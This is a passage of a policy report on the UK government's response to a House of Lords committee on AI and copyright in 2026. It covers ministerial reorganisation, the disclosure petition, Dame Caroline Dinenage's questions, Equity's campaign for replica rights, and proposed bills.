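The decision to watch other countries also has a drawback, because their rules may change in the meantime. Slaughter and May noted that the European Commission had recently called for evidence for a review of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which contains the opt-out that option 3 copied. The Commission was also consulting on the technical protocols for opting out. The British government may therefore have to wait for the EU to settle its rules before it can see how they work.

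### A new prime minister and new departments

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July and reorganised the departments responsible for technology. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which was due to answer the report according to House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee records, no longer exists under that name. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, moved on 20 July to a joint post in the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). He now attends Cabinet. Lisa Nandy remained culture secretary, and her department added "Digital" to its name.

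AI therefore gained a minister in Cabinet, but it was not clear who would represent copyright there. World IP Review's *No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK’s first Cabinet-level AI Minister* noted the omission at the time. Leaving IP out of an announcement is weak evidence of a change in policy, but three months later MPs still did not know who was in charge.

In *Why Andy Burnham needs to offer the music industry protections against AI*, an article for Rolling Stone UK on 17 August, Keeley (2026) praised the new prime minister for cutting business rates for music venues and asked him to read the committee's conclusions. She wrote that the music industry was worth £8 billion to the economy and provided 220,000 jobs. The government had called the creative industries a pillar of future growth, she wrote, and "if it thinks that, it should act on it".

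Her article relied on the claim that copyright and licensing rules "ensure creators get paid for what they do". That overstates how well the existing system works. Her committee had heard that most authors earn little from their books and that some performers sign away all their exclusive rights. Copyright makes it possible for creators to be paid, but the committee had to propose further measures because copyright alone does not ensure that everyone who made a work is paid.

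Ten days later the government published an answer on compulsory disclosure. Phelan had started a petition on Parliament's website, *Protect creators' rights*, for a statutory duty to disclose the works used in training, in enough detail for creators to identify their own. The petition passed 10,000 signatures, the threshold for a government response, in August. It was still far short of the 100,000 needed for Parliament to consider a debate, and was due to close on 29 October.

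The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade signed the government's reply. The government accepted that greater transparency "can help right holders assert their rights", and said the review of creator control would examine what information creators would find useful and what developers could reasonably supply. The review would also help it decide whether government should have a role, "including consideration of proposals such as the statutory transparency duty". The government did not commit to that duty, which the committee had proposed.

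The department set two tests for any requirement: the information must be useful in practice, and the duty must be workable and proportionate. Both tests are sensible, but meeting one makes it harder to meet the other. A photographer would learn too little from an EU-style summary, while developers would call the visual artists' ten-point model disproportionate. A confidential query to a regulator might pass both tests, but the government's answer did not mention this option.

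### Dinenage's six questions

Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the House of Commons committee that oversees the culture department, said in an interview published on 23 September that "we are no further forward than we were two years ago" (ALCS, *Dame Caroline Dinenage MP*, 2026). This is right as a description of the law, but it leaves out the growth of licensing, which she called encouraging, and the government's withdrawal of support for option 3, which it had proposed within those two years.

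On 13 October she sent six questions to Ian Murray, the minister for creative industries, media and online safety, in a letter published by UK Parliament. She asked for answers by 30 October. Murray does not appear to have published a reply by early December, so the government's position has to be inferred from other statements.

| What Dinenage asked about | When it was due | What ministers have said since May |
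|---|---|---|
| Which minister and department lead on AI and copyright | No date | The culture department said it would work with other departments |
| How the AI strategy will reflect copyright and creators' interests | No date | No specific answer |
| The consultation on digital replicas | Summer | It will begin before the end of the year |
| The labelling taskforce and its interim report | Autumn | In August, work on labelling was going ahead |
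| Support for collective licensing, including for small creators | No date | In August, they were establishing a working group and monitoring the market |
| The review of creator control | No date | In August, the work was under way |

#### Who is responsible

The signatures on recent statements suggest that two departments have divided the work. The business department answered the petition on training data, and the culture department has spoken for the government on digital replicas. But the two subjects overlap. A voice actor may want to know whether a developer trained on her recordings and also want to stop the resulting system from imitating her. She could have to follow both departments to find out what protection she will get.

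The split also affects the unsettled terms for training AI on copyrighted work. The business and science department hears from AI companies and investors every day, while the culture department hears from musicians and publishers. In 2025 the two Secretaries of State tried to manage these competing interests by holding joint round tables. Dinenage's question about the AI strategy was partly about whether anyone would still do this once AI policy had its own minister in the Cabinet Office.

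#### Labels, creator control and licensing

Dinenage asked what progress the government had made in "establishing" the labelling taskforce, which implies that she had seen little sign of it. SCL had written in May that ministers had already set it up, while Slaughter and May understood the reply to mean that they would do so. It is unclear whether the taskforce met its autumn deadline.

The review of creator control matters more to the committee's plan because ministers have included disclosure in its scope. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee had asked for a legal duty of disclosure, but the government proposes to use the review to find out whether there are gaps it should address. Ministers have never given a date for the review. Until it appears, they can answer any demand for legislation by saying that work is in progress, as they did in August.

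Industry has moved faster than government on collective licensing. The Copyright Licensing Agency's training licence and the Internet Licensing Collective's agreement with Yahoo both went ahead without new law. Dinenage told ALCS, which itself collects money for writers, that collective licensing was the best way to stop smaller rightsholders from being swallowed up. The government's working group is meant to find out whether the government has any role in helping them to license their work. The group might usefully ask why so many creators' groups had found no buyers, because help with paperwork will not benefit photographers if developers will not negotiate.

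### The delayed consultation on replicas

Ministers and the committee agreed most about digital replicas, yet the consultation had not opened by the end of November. The change of prime minister in the middle of summer probably explains some of the delay.

Equity, the performers' union, has used the wait to press for broad personality rights. It called for them after Nandy pledged to "tackle abusive and non-consensual images" (Equity, 2026), and *Protect Performers*, a petition on Megaphone UK, asks her for the same thing. On 30 November the union published an open letter to her signed by well-known actors (Euronews, *Judi Dench and Cate Blanchett among actors urging UK government*, 2026). The union said more than 5,000 members had signed (Inquisitr, *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights*, 2026).

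Under Equity's plan, professional performers would have a property right that let them license their likeness for agreed uses and periods, so a voice actor could charge for a replica. Everyone, including politicians and members of the public, could object to unauthorised replicas and false attribution. A teenager could use this right to seek the removal of a humiliating video.

The plan covers mannerisms and movement as well as appearance and voice. This goes beyond the Danish bill's general protection and again raises the problem of imitating style, since many actors could share a way of walking or pausing before a line. If the right applied only to replicas that viewers would recognise as a particular person, mannerisms could be part of the evidence that a replica depicts that person. But if mannerisms were protected by themselves, an animator might need permission to give a cartoon character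 a famous actor's shrug.

Anyone who makes or shares a fake intimate image of a person without consent is already breaking UK law, as Inquisitr points out, so the signatories overstated their case when they wrote that "there are no protections in place". John Enser, a copyright expert at the law firm CMS, said that someone who uses an actor's voice to make a deepfake has "probably infringed someone's IP rights", but that a film studio, not the actor, may own the rights in the performance. He agreed with the union that performers have no direct protection and that giving them any would require a new law.

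Contracts can give performers some protection in the meantime. In late November Equity's members were voting on an agreement with Pact, the producers' trade body, that includes terms on digital replicas, though the union had failed to win a safeguard on deleting them. Even a stronger agreement would bind only the producers who were party to it, so it would not have helped a band that a stranger had imitated with a music generator.

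The culture department told reporters that it would look at ways to safeguard image rights "while protecting legitimate innovation", and that the consultation on replicas would begin before the end of the year. The 2024 consultation on copyright and AI ran for ten weeks, and the government then took almost ten months to publish the results. At that pace, a replicas consultation that opened at the end of December would produce results around the end of 2027, and legislation would come later.

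### Debates and possible bills

The Lords do not appear to have debated the committee's report. The delay is not yet unusual, since peers debated *At risk* about six months after publication and *Large language models and generative AI* more than nine months after. A debate would oblige a minister to answer for the policy in public, though it would not change the law. That public answer could matter more than usual while responsibility for the policy is unclear.

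Chi Onwurah, a Labour backbencher, planned to introduce a related bill on 9 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives an MP a short speech in the Commons to make the case for a bill. Such bills seldom become law without government support. The bill, *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, would ban creating a "digital twin" of a person without their explicit consent. Children under 13 could not give consent, and uses such as educational research would be exempt.

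Her main target was the profiles that technology companies build from people's purchases, friends and viewing habits to predict what they will do. She said the definition would also cover deepfakes and personal likeness, but her provisional wording requires a twin to have characteristics such as speech, knowledge, personality or preferences. A talking replica of an actor would qualify, but a fake photograph might not. Requiring consent would give the actor a veto, but not the property right that Equity wants. The exemptions could also cover dead people, whom Denmark proposes to protect for 50 years. The bill would not address the copying of works for training.

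A government bill on AI would be a more promising vehicle, but there isn't one. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator, mainly to protect privacy, equality and people's ability to obtain redress. The Lords committee had declined to name a regulator, and this new one could fill that gap by also receiving confidential records of training data. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the law on AI safety, including the lack of powers to examine models and to stop dangerous ones. None of the ten concerned copyright, although the report had a separate chapter on digital rights.

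Ministers have not agreed to legislate. Narayan (2026) told the chair of the Commons business committee on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration. He described the safety and security of the British people as the government's overriding priority. Copyright could easily be a minor concern in a bill written with that priority.

Burnham has since indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek agreement on human oversight, independent checks, beneficial use and the disclosure of risks and incidents, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Disclosing risks and incidents is different from disclosing whose work a model was trained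 on, so an agreement could achieve all of these aims without giving creators anything they have asked for. Waiting for it would also delay the AI bill, which is the most obvious place for a duty to disclose training material.

The committee's proposals do not have to wait for an AI bill, however. Ministers could introduce a short copyright bill, or peers could try to amend another government bill, as they did with the Data (Use and Access) Bill. Each time peers added a disclosure duty to that bill, the Commons rejected it, and a minister said a bill about data was the wrong place for it. With no AI bill in prospect, peers would have good reason to ask which bill would be suitable.

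Some of the committee's aims need no legislation. In her May statement, reproduced by Wired-Gov, Keeley said the new Sovereign AI Fund let the government insist on greater transparency and respect for copyright from the companies it supports. Ministers could make this a condition of funding immediately. This would affect only companies that want the funding, and the developers that matter most to British rightsholders are large American ones that do not need it. But it would test whether British companies can meet a detailed disclosure requirement, which is part of what the government says it is trying to find out.

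### March 2027

The committee asked for a final decision on AI and copyright by 6 March 2027, 12 months after its report. Three months before that date, ministers had not published the review of creator control, and the Court of Appeal had not ruled in the Getty case. The government has promised a full economic assessment if it proposes legislation, but it has not proposed any.

The government could still rule out an exception with an opt-out by the deadline. This needs the least work because it requires only a statement. Australia's government made a similar one in October 2025. Nandy had already told the committee that there was no workable proposal on the table. A disclosure duty would take longer, but ministers could agree to one in principle and decide later how much detail to require. The committee expected only a decision by the deadline, not a new law.

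Ministers never accepted the date, so they would break no promise by missing it. The summer deadline for the replicas consultation was their own.
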